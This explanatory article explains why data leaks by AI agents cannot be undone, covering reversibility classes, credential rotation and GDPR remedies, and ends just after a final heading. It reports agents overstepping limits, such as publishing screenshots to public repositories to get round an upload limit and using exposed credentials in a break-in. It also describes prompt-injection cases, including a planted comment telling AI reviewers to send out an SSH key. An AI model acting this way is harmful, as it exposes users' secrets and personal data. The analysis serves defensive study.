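# Data leaks by AI agents and why they cannot be undone

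## What does it mean for an AI agent to leak data?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account, with ordinary software carrying out the actions. It leaks data when its actions give a person or organisation information they had no right to. For example, an agent might post a password in a public comment or mention someone's health in an email to the wrong colleague. The technical term for this is "disclosure". "Exfiltration" usually means only that an attacker, a hijacked agent or the agent itself deliberately moves data out, but *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in large language models, also classifies accidental leaks as exfiltration.

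An owner who has prepared can undo many of an agent's mistakes, for example by restoring a deleted folder from a backup. A backup can't undo a leak, because somebody else still has a copy of the data.

An agent can also leak information without repeating it word for word. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that deal with outsiders, counts paraphrase as disclosure. It also counts confirming or denying a sensitive fact, or making an edit or annotation that lets the recipient infer the fact. By that definition, an assistant that replies "I can't discuss her medical leave" has disclosed that there is a medical leave.

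Agents handle such material because their work requires it. Mahloujifar and Fairoze (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, list calendars, credentials, health records and financial data among the things an agent must hold to be useful beyond simple chat. *GapLeak* (2026) similarly notes that agents that browse the web and fill in forms need the user's personal details to do the job. These agents deal with websites on their own, and the details can spread across several sites without the user's knowledge.

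### How an agent works

The software developer Simon Willison describes agents as language models that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The surrounding software first assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model reads this text and writes a continuation. If the continuation is a tool call (the name of a tool and the details to pass to it), the software runs the tool, which might open a file, query a database or send an email. The software then adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which writes the next step. The loop repeats until the task is done.

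The model only writes text, and the software acts on that text to use files and network connections. Developers can therefore place checks between the model and the software.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that with a chatbot, a company could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the final answer. An agent can leak data in many more places. Sensitive data can appear in the database query the agent writes, in the details it passes to a tool or in a message to another agent. It can also remain in the agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, and resurface later in front of a different user. Coding agents have wide access too. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, so by default they can open any file the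 developer can.

The loop also puts everything into one stream of text, which matters for leaks. The user's request, a web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as the same kind of material, with no hard barrier between what it should obey and what it should only read. Chen (2026), in *Prompt Injection, Program Analysis for Security*, a lecture at the University of Maryland, calls this fault "data treated as instruction" and gives an example. A user who is ill asks an assistant to email everyone they are due to meet that day and cancel. Somebody else has written a line in one calendar entry ordering the assistant to send the entire calendar to an outside address. The assistant has to read the calendar to find out whom to email, so it reads that order too.

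Prompt injection occurs when text from an untrusted source enters the model's input and redirects the model from its user's task. This definition follows UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, slides from a 2026 course by the computer scientist Emmett Witchel. The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In a direct injection, the attacker controls the prompt itself. In an indirect one, the attacker controls a file, web page, email or tool result that the agent reads later. The user may see nothing wrong, because the attacker can hide the text in a part of an email that the mail program never displays. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions doesn't help much because, according to the slides, it relies on the component under attack to guard against the attack.

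### How a leak starts

Agents leak data even when nobody is attacking them, though prompt injection attacks get most of the attention. Leaks can be divided into those caused by hijacking, those caused by carelessness, and those in which the agent sends data out on its own initiative to finish a task.

**Hijacking.** OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a demonstration by security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Guan opened a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) on the code-hosting site GitHub and typed a malicious instruction into its title. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that examines pull requests, then posted its own API key (a secret that lets a program use an online service) as a comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Because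 the agent published the key on GitHub itself, the researchers did not need their own server to receive it.

An agent can leak data through **carelessness** when its task is legitimate and nobody interferes, but it takes more data than the task needs. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* relays a case from the security company NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a settings file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it collected all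 of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they run), exposed more passwords, and then recommended replacing them.

The account comes from NordLayer, whose own monitoring product detected the leak. One can also dispute how serious the leak was. Any agent whose model runs on another company's servers sends that company whatever it reads, and whether the company is authorised to receive it depends on what the customer agreed to. But the customer had presumably not agreed to share production passwords, and the assistant had no use for them.

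Tests show a similar pattern. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), human reviewers read a tenth of the recorded runs and found that agents generally handled obvious secrets such as passwords well. The agents made mistakes when a simulated user kept pushing or when the context was subtler, such as when an agent put a user's personal access tokens into an email.

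Sometimes an agent leaks data on its own initiative, because sending the data out is a step in its plan. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on September 29, 2026, describes the largest known example. Developers had asked coding agents to change the look of a program and show reviewers screenshots from before and after. GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line. Some of them got around this by creating a repository (a project folder on GitHub) that anyone could read and putting the screenshots there.

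Glow counted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed billing records for a utility company. They were in a developer's personal GitHub account, where the manufacturer's security team did not see them, and they were still online when Glow got in touch. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at a software vendor had saved the workaround as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

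Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its lab, using Anthropic's Claude Code agent and a toy version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers had to be able to see the images and that GitHub could not display them from the private repository, so it made a public one. Every step served the request, but the reasoning Glow quotes does not mention who else might see the images.

Glow's figures deserve some caution because the company sells security software. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) notes that Glow did not name the organisations. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) adds that Glow did not disclose how it found and counted the images or whether outsiders had taken copies. In about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, a tool that publishes screenshots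 for code reviews, so some of the uploads may have resulted as much from a person's choice of tool as from an agent's plan. The lab reproduction is stronger evidence than the count because it shows an agent resorting to a public repository without an attacker or an instruction to do so. On September 1, GitHub removed part of the obstacle by releasing a version of its command-line tool that can attach files to pull requests.

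In a similar case, OpenAI found 53 instances in which its own research agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI told reporters that it had run the data through a privacy filter beforehand and could no longer link it to individual users, but it did not specify whether the pictures showed identifiable people (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*). Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* contrasts this with an ordinary breach, in which an outside hacker steals the data, because the company's own agents moved the images out while carrying out tasks.

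A defence against one route can be useless against another. A filter that looks for malicious instructions might have caught the one in Guan's title, but it would have found nothing in the settings file or the screenshots, because nobody had written anything malicious.

### Credentials, personal data and confidential documents

What leaked matters as much as how, because the owner's options afterwards depend on it.

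A credential is a secret that grants access, such as a password, a token or a private key. Its owner can rotate it, which means replacing it and making the old one invalid. The outsider still has the old credential but can no longer use it to gain access.

Personal data, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be replaced after a leak. It is also unusual in that sending it to the wrong person can be enough to leak it. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes an assistant that drafts an email to a man's current manager and mentions that he is talking to other companies about a job. The information is true, and the assistant may have been allowed to read it. Lahjouji and Colaco class this as the right data going to the wrong recipient, and a filter that only searches for strings resembling passwords or account numbers will miss it.

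Confidential documents include source code, contracts and unreleased plans. The owner cannot invalidate these either, although the harm from a leak often decreases after a certain date. For example, a screenshot of an unreleased feature is much less useful to a competitor once the feature has launched.

Real leaks tend to mix the three. The settings file in NordLayer's case contained only credentials, but one was for a human resources system, and whoever used it might then have read employees' records. Glow's screenshots included both billing records and unreleased features. Glow advises affected companies to remove the images everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and rotate any secrets legible in them, which is the only step that works without the cooperation of the people who hold the copies.

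### Prompts, sandboxes and checkpoints

One standard control for developers who use agents is the approval prompt, which stops the agent before an action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. In its guide to coding with agents, the software company Software Mansion says the usual security model for these products requires explicit human approval for every potentially dangerous action.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network destinations the agent can reach. In a talk on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, the speaker lists several ways to build one on a developer's own machine, including containers (sealed-off environments with their own files) and restrictions that the operating system enforces. The speaker discusses network access separately, which makes sense because an agent confined to certain folders can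 still have an open connection to the internet. Traffic that leaves the agent's environment is called egress.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that copy. Programmers have long worked this way with Git, which records successive versions of their code, so they are fairly relaxed about letting an agent edit files.

### A stranger's pull request

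Witchel's slides include a scenario that tests all of these controls against a single attack. A developer who maintains a software project receives a pull request from a stranger. The developer gives an agent the routine job of reviewing the change and running its tests.

The stranger has added a comment to the pull request's test configuration file. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer skips them when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the code. This comment is addressed to AI reviewers and claims that the project's automated testing service needs diagnostic information before the tests can run. It includes a command that sends the "diagnostic information" to a web address with a plausible name for a testing service. What the command actually sends is the developer's private SSH key, a file that proves the developer's identity to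 other computers, so anyone who has it can log in as them.

The agent has to read the comment to review the change. The key is on the same machine, outside the project in the developer's home folder, and the agent runs with the developer's permissions.

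## Why can a disclosure not be undone when a deleted file can be restored?

Suppose the reviewing agent runs the command in the stranger's pull request, and the developer notices ten minutes later and rolls the machine back to a checkpoint from that morning. The rollback returns every file to its earlier state, including the SSH key, which was never missing because the command only copied it. The stranger still has that copy and can use it to log in as the developer.

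A backup can undo a deletion because it restores the missing file to a machine the developer controls. The leak left the files on that machine intact and put a file on the stranger's machine, which the developer's backup software can't reach.

The developer also can't recover the key the way an owner recovers a stolen bicycle. When the owner gets the bicycle back, the thief no longer has it, but the stranger can copy a key in a fraction of a second and may have several copies before anybody asks for the first. If the stranger promises to delete them, the developer can't check, because somebody who kept a copy on a memory stick can make the same promise and show the same empty folder as somebody who deleted them all. The stranger may also remember the information after deleting every copy. That hardly matters for a key, which is a long string of random-looking characters and hard to memorize,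 but it matters a great deal for a diagnosis or a planned merger.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without another person stepping in. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

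A deleted folder can meet all three conditions. The developer has a backup and can write to their own disk, and nobody outside has relied on the folder being gone. The leaked key fails the condition about outsiders as soon as it reaches the stranger. It arguably fails the condition about authority too, since the developer has no right to write to the stranger's disk. Getting that access wouldn't help much, because by the time the police seized the laptop and let the developer wipe it, the stranger might have copied the key elsewhere or used it.

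The condition about outsiders also covers actions that are not leaks. If an agent mistakenly lowers a price on a shop's public website, the shop can restore the old price within minutes, but customers who ordered in the meantime have already acted on the lower price.

Restoring a file can also go wrong. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file followed by a colleague's. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that took account of both edits removed only the agent's when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line. These problems arise inside a system that the owner controls, and better backups and merging can reduce them, but no backup can change what a stranger has read after a disclosure.

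A rollback can even lead to a second leak. An agent restored to a checkpoint loses its record of everything it did after that checkpoint, so it may send the same data again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent retries after a restore.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by what recovering from them would require. They assume that each action succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctions.

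| Class | What recovery would take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Running a read-only database query |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, if no outsider has observed the change | Saving a new version of some code in Git |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later delete |
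| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or an effort with no known limit | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing available would recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending content to an outsider |

The suggested policy lets an agent perform R0 actions freely but requires a person to authorise R4 actions. An action takes the class of its worst effect. The software treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4.

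An owner can lower an action's class by changing the circumstances and documenting the reason. For example, Waghmare and Sufi assign class R4 to a database-writing tool that makes each change permanent before anyone can cancel it, but they could restore the old values when they had saved them beforehand. Their rules don't let an owner lower the class of a disclosure. A saved copy helps only when the owner would otherwise lose the data. After a leak, the owner still has the data but no longer has exclusive access to it, which a saved copy can't restore.

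Waghmare and Sufi class a message meant for outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete it later. But when an action changes something and notifies people only as a side effect, they class it by whether the owner can reverse the change. Suppose an agent adds the name of a clinic to a calendar entry, and the calendar software emails the new version to everyone invited. The agent can easily reverse the edit, so on a literal reading the action gets a low class, although the invitees now know about the clinic. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between these two cases needs clearer guidance.

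### When reading becomes risky

The same action can be harmless at the start of a session and irreversible later. An agent that fetches a web page before it has opened any files has little to leak. Once it has read an SSH key, it could put the key in the URL it requests, and whoever runs the website would receive it.

Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore keeps track of the session. After the agent has read data, the software raises a call to R4 if it could send something out, unless every destination is on the owner's list of permitted destinations (the allowlist). The rule does not depend on recognising a secret, so it still applies when the agent paraphrases one. Its weakness is the allowlist. In Guan's demonstration the agent posted its API key on GitHub, and a project hosted on GitHub would very probably have GitHub on its allowlist.

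Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs and counted how often their rule would have required stopping to ask a person. The runs came from two public test suites: AgentDojo, which exposes agents to prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which includes airline, retail and telecom tasks. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their rule would have stopped all 29 actions. A simpler rule that distinguishes only reading from writing would have stopped 18.

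All 11 extra cases depend on counting web retrieval as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading, their rule also stopped only 18. The replay is therefore better evidence about which actions to count as sending data out than about the software. Counting web retrieval seems right, because requesting a page sends something to a computer that somebody else runs.

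Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rule would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the read/write rule. But 1,112 of those runs came from tau-squared-bench, where the two rules required approval equally often. In the 97 AgentDojo runs, the counts were 85 and 76. All 11 of the new rule's extra catches came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. In the 21 attack-free runs there, it would have required approval 47 times against 34, over a third more often. An organisation whose agents mostly read the web and post messages should expect an increase closer to that.

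All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. A replay also can't show what would have happened after a pause, because the person asked might have approved the attack.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0 (no effect) and 115 in R4 (irreversible), so they classed more than half of the 203 tools with any effect as irreversible. This counts the tools on offer, not how often agents use them. The 115 also include tools that overwrite data, so not all of them can leak it.

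The labels are drafts written with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, and his ratings matched only 75 of the labels. He was not an independent judge, because he is one of the two authors and, for 139 tools, he approved ratings proposed by an AI.

When Sufi disagreed with the draft, he usually chose a higher class, doing so in 67 cases and choosing a lower one in six. He kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might observe the result or who could carry out the recovery. These results suggest that people will find it harder to agree that an action is fully restorable than that it is irreversible, but one assisted review isn't enough to establish this.

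### Compensation in database theory

The idea of offsetting an irreversible action comes from database research. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The system can cancel a transaction in progress, but once it commits, the changes are permanent. Gray (1981) compared transactions to contracts. Nobody can undo a committed transaction, so the parties adjust a bad one through further transactions, including legal redress.

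Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, applied this to long-running transactions that make others wait. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, so that other work could proceed in between. If the series fails partway through, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. In a travel booking, that might mean cancelling the flight after the hotel turns out to be full. Cancelling frees the seat but may not restore everything to how it was, because another traveller may have seen a full flight and taken the train.

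A 1990 paper, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, defines "dependent transactions" as those affected by reading what the original transaction wrote. Its recovery method deliberately leaves their effects in place. This is close to Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has seen the changed state. A database ran the dependent transactions itself, so it can in principle list them, whereas the owner of a leaked file often doesn't know who has read it.

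### Can a correction repair a sent message?

Researchers who apply these ideas to agents disagree about messages. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They divide actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can compensate for and those that are irreversible. They count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, just as it can cancel a ticket and pay the fee. They also say that no planner, however good, can unsend an email, which is consistent with their definition of a compensable action as one without an exact inverse.

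*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. It presents TaskVM, a prototype that lets people supervise agents operating ordinary applications through the screen. The paper calls an erroneous notification "compensatable" because a cancellation message can follow it, and reserves "irreversible" for actions such as settling a payment or deleting an archive. It does not claim that compensation undoes what happened, and before a rollback TaskVM marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically.

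*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It scores each action from 0 to 1 by how well an agent could reverse it. An action that the agent can only compensate for gets partial credit, reduced by losses such as a cancellation fee, and an action with an external side effect gets 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, so a single external side effect reduces the whole sequence's score to 0.

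The disagreement is easier to resolve by asking what is wrong with the message. If an agent tells a team that a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Thursday, the harm comes from a false belief, which a correction replaces with a true one. If the agent tells the wrong team that a colleague starts chemotherapy on Tuesday, the message is accurate, so there is nothing to correct. A second email asking everyone to disregard the first may only draw attention to it. The classifications by Zhai and by Yang therefore work only for the first kind of message.

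Compensation can also fail because it depends on somebody finding the result acceptable. Zhai and colleagues judge the outcome by whether it fits the user's new instructions. Waghmare and Sufi require the actor whose authority is in question to accept what remains. When an agent leaks a colleague's diagnosis, the person with the most to lose may be neither the user nor that actor. An apologetic email might satisfy a manager but may well not satisfy the colleague.

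Zhai and colleagues also count fetching a web page among the actions that change nothing and never need a rollback. That is reasonable when the only concern is a change of plan, but anyone looking for leaks under the same assumption would have missed 11 of the 29 attack actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay.

### What trade-secret law says about lost exclusivity

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of disclosure decades earlier in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), when it considered what a company loses when others obtain its secret data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. Congress amended the pesticide law in 1978 to let the EPA disclose much of this data to the public and use some of it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto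 argued that the government was taking its property without compensation.

The Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property where state law recognises them as such. The right to exclude others is central to that property, and the holder loses that right once others have the data. Monsanto could still use its own copy to develop new products, but the Court called this irrelevant to the loss. The data was valuable as a trade secret because it gave Monsanto an advantage over competitors who lacked access to it. The developer with the SSH key is in much the same position, because the original key is intact but has lost its value as a secret.

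A lower court had barred the EPA from applying the disputed provisions, but the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could seek compensation from the government for any taking. Compensation pays for the lost advantage, but competitors still know what they learned. The Court did not rule that lost secrecy is beyond repair, however, so the availability of compensation supports the comparison less than the Court's reasoning about exclusivity does.

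The precedent fits some leaks better than others. It concerned disclosure by a government, and Monsanto could base a claim only on data it had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Its reasoning about competitive advantage suits source code and product plans but is of little use to patients, because they lose privacy rather than a market position.

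### Is "irreversible" too strong a word?

Many leaks do no lasting damage, but even those cannot be undone. When a secret expires, as the date of a product launch does, the information becomes useless or public, but the outsider still knows it. Expiry also doesn't reverse any harm done earlier. A competitor who learned the date in March and brought its own launch forward has already gained from the leak.

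Trusted recipients are a harder case. If an agent sends a contract to the wrong lawyer at the firm that represents the company, the lawyer will probably delete it and say so, and the company may reasonably carry on as if nothing had happened. In the Monsanto case the Court wrote that an owner's property right ends on disclosure to people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality" of the secret, which implies that the right can survive disclosure to people who are. When the recipient is an employee, the company may control the mailbox and be able to remove the message before anyone opens it. It can then actually undo the mistake, because no outsider has seen anything.

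In the lawyer's case, though, the company is relying on a person's honesty, and the agent had no way to guarantee that it would pick an honest person. A system that classifies actions before they happen can't count on that, so it makes sense to treat sending the contract as irreversible, even if the company later decides that this mistake did no harm.

Encryption can prevent a disclosure even when an outsider obtains a file, because the outsider can't read a well-encrypted file without the key. For this protection to last, the key must stay secret and the encryption must stay unbroken for as long as the contents matter. The owner can strengthen the encryption on their own copy but not on the outsider's, so if the original key leaks five years later, the outsider can read the old file then. Encryption on the disk also doesn't help if an agent that can read the file in order to work on it sends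 out the readable contents.

These objections mostly concern harm, which is a separate question from whether somebody else now has the information. Waghmare and Sufi also separate the two, and do not offer their classes as a measure of severity. Telling an outsider what the team ordered for lunch is irreversible but trivial. An agent that sends the payroll to the wrong account may recover all the money, but some employees may have missed their rent by then.

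The owner of leaked information usually can't reduce the number of people who have it, but can often limit what they can do with it. For instance, the developer can rotate the SSH key, but that doesn't undo anything the stranger already did with the old one, such as copying files from the accounts it opened.

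## What can be repaired after a leak, and how quickly?

The developer whose SSH key has leaked can make the stranger's copy useless by rotating the key. An SSH key has a private half, which is kept on the developer's computer, and a public half, which is kept on every machine the developer logs in to. Each machine uses the public half to check that whoever is connecting has the private half. To rotate the key, the developer generates a new pair and puts the new public half on those machines. The machines then accept both pairs, so the stranger can still get in until the developer deletes the old public half from every machine, including any forgotten test servers.

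Before the developer replaced the key, the stranger may have copied files or used the key to create their own account. Replacing the key won't close that account, and a connection that was already open can stay open until somebody ends it. After replacing the key, the developer therefore has to read the logs of every machine that accepted it, going back to the time of the leak. Those logs may be incomplete, and an intruder with enough access can alter them.

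Rotation can also cause an outage, because every program that still uses the old key stops working when the owner disables it. For this reason, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, lets each user hold two access keys at once. The owner moves the programs to the new key, disables the old one, waits to see whether anything breaks, and then deletes it. After a leak there may be no time for that, and the owner has to choose between causing an outage now and leaving the leaked key active for another day.

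### How soon does somebody use a leaked key?

Researchers have measured how quickly attackers use leaked credentials by leaking decoys, which are working credentials for accounts that hold nothing of value and record every use. Gamazo and Quist (2023), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this with AWS keys in *CloudKeys in the Air*. Their system copied a random public project, added a key, uploaded the result to GitHub and monitored the account. An attacker found and used a key within five minutes of the upload.

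The attacker was renting machines on other people's accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Between August 30 and October 6, 2023, Gamazo and Quist counted 474 machines that were probably part of the operation. AWS also scans GitHub for its own keys and restricted the exposed ones within about two minutes, but Gamazo and Quist suspected that the attacker was also finding keys that AWS had missed. The consumer website Comparitech ran a similar trial and reported the result in *It takes hackers 1 minute to find and abuse credentials exposed on GitHub*.

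Leaked email passwords seem to attract attention more slowly. Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, set up 100 Gmail accounts and leaked the passwords through public text-sharing sites, underground forums and malware. Over seven months they recorded 327 accesses. For the accounts leaked on text-sharing sites, 80% of the accesses came in the first 25 days, compared with 60% for the forums and 40% for the malware. Some visitors only checked that the password worked. Others, whom the researchers call "gold diggers", searched the messages for anything valuable.

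The difference in speed makes sense because a program can recognise an AWS key in public code by its format, and the thief can make money from it at once, while a person has to log in to a mailbox and look through it.

These experiments measure how quickly thieves use keys leaked in places they are known to search. An attacker may use a key even sooner if a prompt injection sends it to them directly, because they don't have to find it. A key that an agent emails to a colleague may never be misused. The five-minute figure is therefore best read as a warning about public code, not as a typical delay.

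### How long do leaked keys keep working?

Owners are far slower to revoke leaked credentials than thieves are to use them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the leaked credentials the company confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025. When it retested the same set in January 2026, over 64% still worked.

More recent leaks look worse, as one would expect when owners have had less time.

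| Year GitGuardian found the credential | Still valid | No longer valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% | 36% |
| 2023 | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | 77% | 23% |

Each row of the table covers different credentials, so the rows can't be read as a single curve on which about a quarter of owners act early and hardly anyone acts later. The 2022 set lost about six percentage points in its fourth year, while the gap between the 2022 and 2023 rows is only two points.

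GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, which gives it an interest in showing that companies neglect them. The percentages also cover only credentials that still worked when GitGuardian checked them. They exclude keys that owners had already replaced, so the share of all leaked keys that stay valid must be lower. GitGuardian says that many of the working ones are low-impact, and that teams delay because they can't replace keys without risking an outage in the systems their customers use.

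*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) tracked secrets people had posted on GitHub and found that only about 19% had been removed after 16 days, most of them within the first day. The study measured whether the secrets were still visible. Deleting a key from a web page doesn't disable it, so even the 19% may include keys that thieves could still use.

Thieves can exploit a cloud key leaked in public code within minutes, while owners often take years to respond. Even someone who reads an alert a few hours late is probably too late to stop them. Software can sometimes act in time. GitHub automatically revokes its own access tokens when it finds them in public projects. It can do this because it issued the tokens and can see where they leaked. No such scan covers a key that an agent has put in a private message.

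Rotating a leaked key late is still worthwhile, because as long as the key works, anyone who finds it can use it, not just the first thief. AI agents now find and use such keys too. OpenAI has reported that its models used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services during their break-in at the AI software library Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why can't personal data be reissued?

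Some personal data works like a credential. A bank can replace a leaked card number within days, and a government can issue a new passport with a new number. The old numbers are useful to a thief only as long as some institution accepts them, and the institution can stop accepting them.

A diagnosis can't be reissued like a credential because it is a fact about the patient. An employer who learns of it can use it without any system having to accept it. A face or fingerprint is a harder case because people use it as a credential but can't change it.

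The best-known loss of fingerprints happened at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. In 2015 OPM announced that intruders had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The forms behind those records ask people applying for sensitive jobs about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. OPM first said the stolen data included 1.1 million people's fingerprints, then raised the number to 5.6 million that September.

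According to *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, attackers took the fingerprint data in late March 2015, and OPM discovered the intrusion in April. A few weeks is quick for a breach of this kind, but the fingerprints had already been taken. OPM said at the time that experts thought the scope for misusing them was limited, but that this could change as technology developed. It could not offer much more reassurance, because the people affected will have the same fingerprints in 2050. Someone who unlocks a door with a thumb could switch to an index finger, but background checks normally record all ten fingers, so that print has probably leaked too.

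Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Biometrics-Based Authentication Systems*, proposed that a system should store a deliberately distorted version of each fingerprint. If the stored version leaks, the system switches to a different distortion and enrols everyone again. This is a good way to make records replaceable when designing a fingerprint system, but it does not help a person whose undistorted fingerprint someone else already has.

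The US government offered victims of the OPM breach help with the consequences. Congress required it to provide identity protection through at least fiscal year 2026, with at least $5 million of identity theft insurance. In 2022 a court approved a $63 million settlement, which paid at least $700 to people who could show out-of-pocket costs or lost paid time. These measures help a victim of fraud much more than an official whose family contacts and debts are now known to a foreign intelligence service. Congress was most worried about this intelligence use of the data.

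### What does the GDPR offer after a leak?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has the most developed set of duties for this situation. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so an organisation can't avoid those duties by arguing that its own agent sent the email and nobody hacked it.

The organisation must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, interprets this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has happened. The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long data can be exposed before the organisation notices. In NordLayer's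 case, the coding assistant leaked passwords for three weeks, and a company without monitoring might not have noticed even then.

If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell them. This notice can be the most useful part of the law, because people who know their bank details have leaked can call the bank. It helps less when a former colleague has read a patient's diagnosis, since the patient can prepare to talk about it but can't undo the disclosure.

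People can also demand that an organisation erase their data, and it must do so unless it has a legal ground for keeping them. After a leak, the difficulty is finding the organisations that hold copies. A patient can ask the hospital to delete its own record, but that leaves the leaked copies in place. If the hospital made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations holding copies that the patient wants them deleted, but it can only tell those it can identify. A thief will ignore the request, and the GDPR doesn't apply to someone who keeps a copy for purely personal or household purposes.

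Courts can award damages for harm that isn't financial. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's pay to the wrong person on a networking site, a mistake an AI agent could easily make too. The recipient, a former colleague of the applicant, asked him whether he was looking for a job. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that fear or annoyance caused by losing control of personal data can count as damage if the applicant proves he felt it.

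In *BL v MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the Court said that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse is not enough for damages if the person who received the documents never learned what was in them. An electronics shop had mistakenly given a customer's contract, with his address and income, to another customer, and staff got it back within about half an hour. The Court's condition resembles Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has seen the change. The shop recovered the only copy before anyone read it, which is rarely possible with email.

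Compensation can be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which strangers had collected data from about 533 million Facebook accounts. The court accepted that losing control of the data is damage even without proof of misuse, and suggested that around €100 might be appropriate.

The law gives organisations a reason to prevent leaks and to admit to them, which may protect other people in future. But someone whose data has already leaked can use these rights only against those a court or regulator can reach, and that may not include whoever has the copy.

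### The 53 images OpenAI's agents posted

All of these remedies depend on someone knowing whose data leaked. In its disclosure of September 25, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't find this out for a leak it was responsible for.

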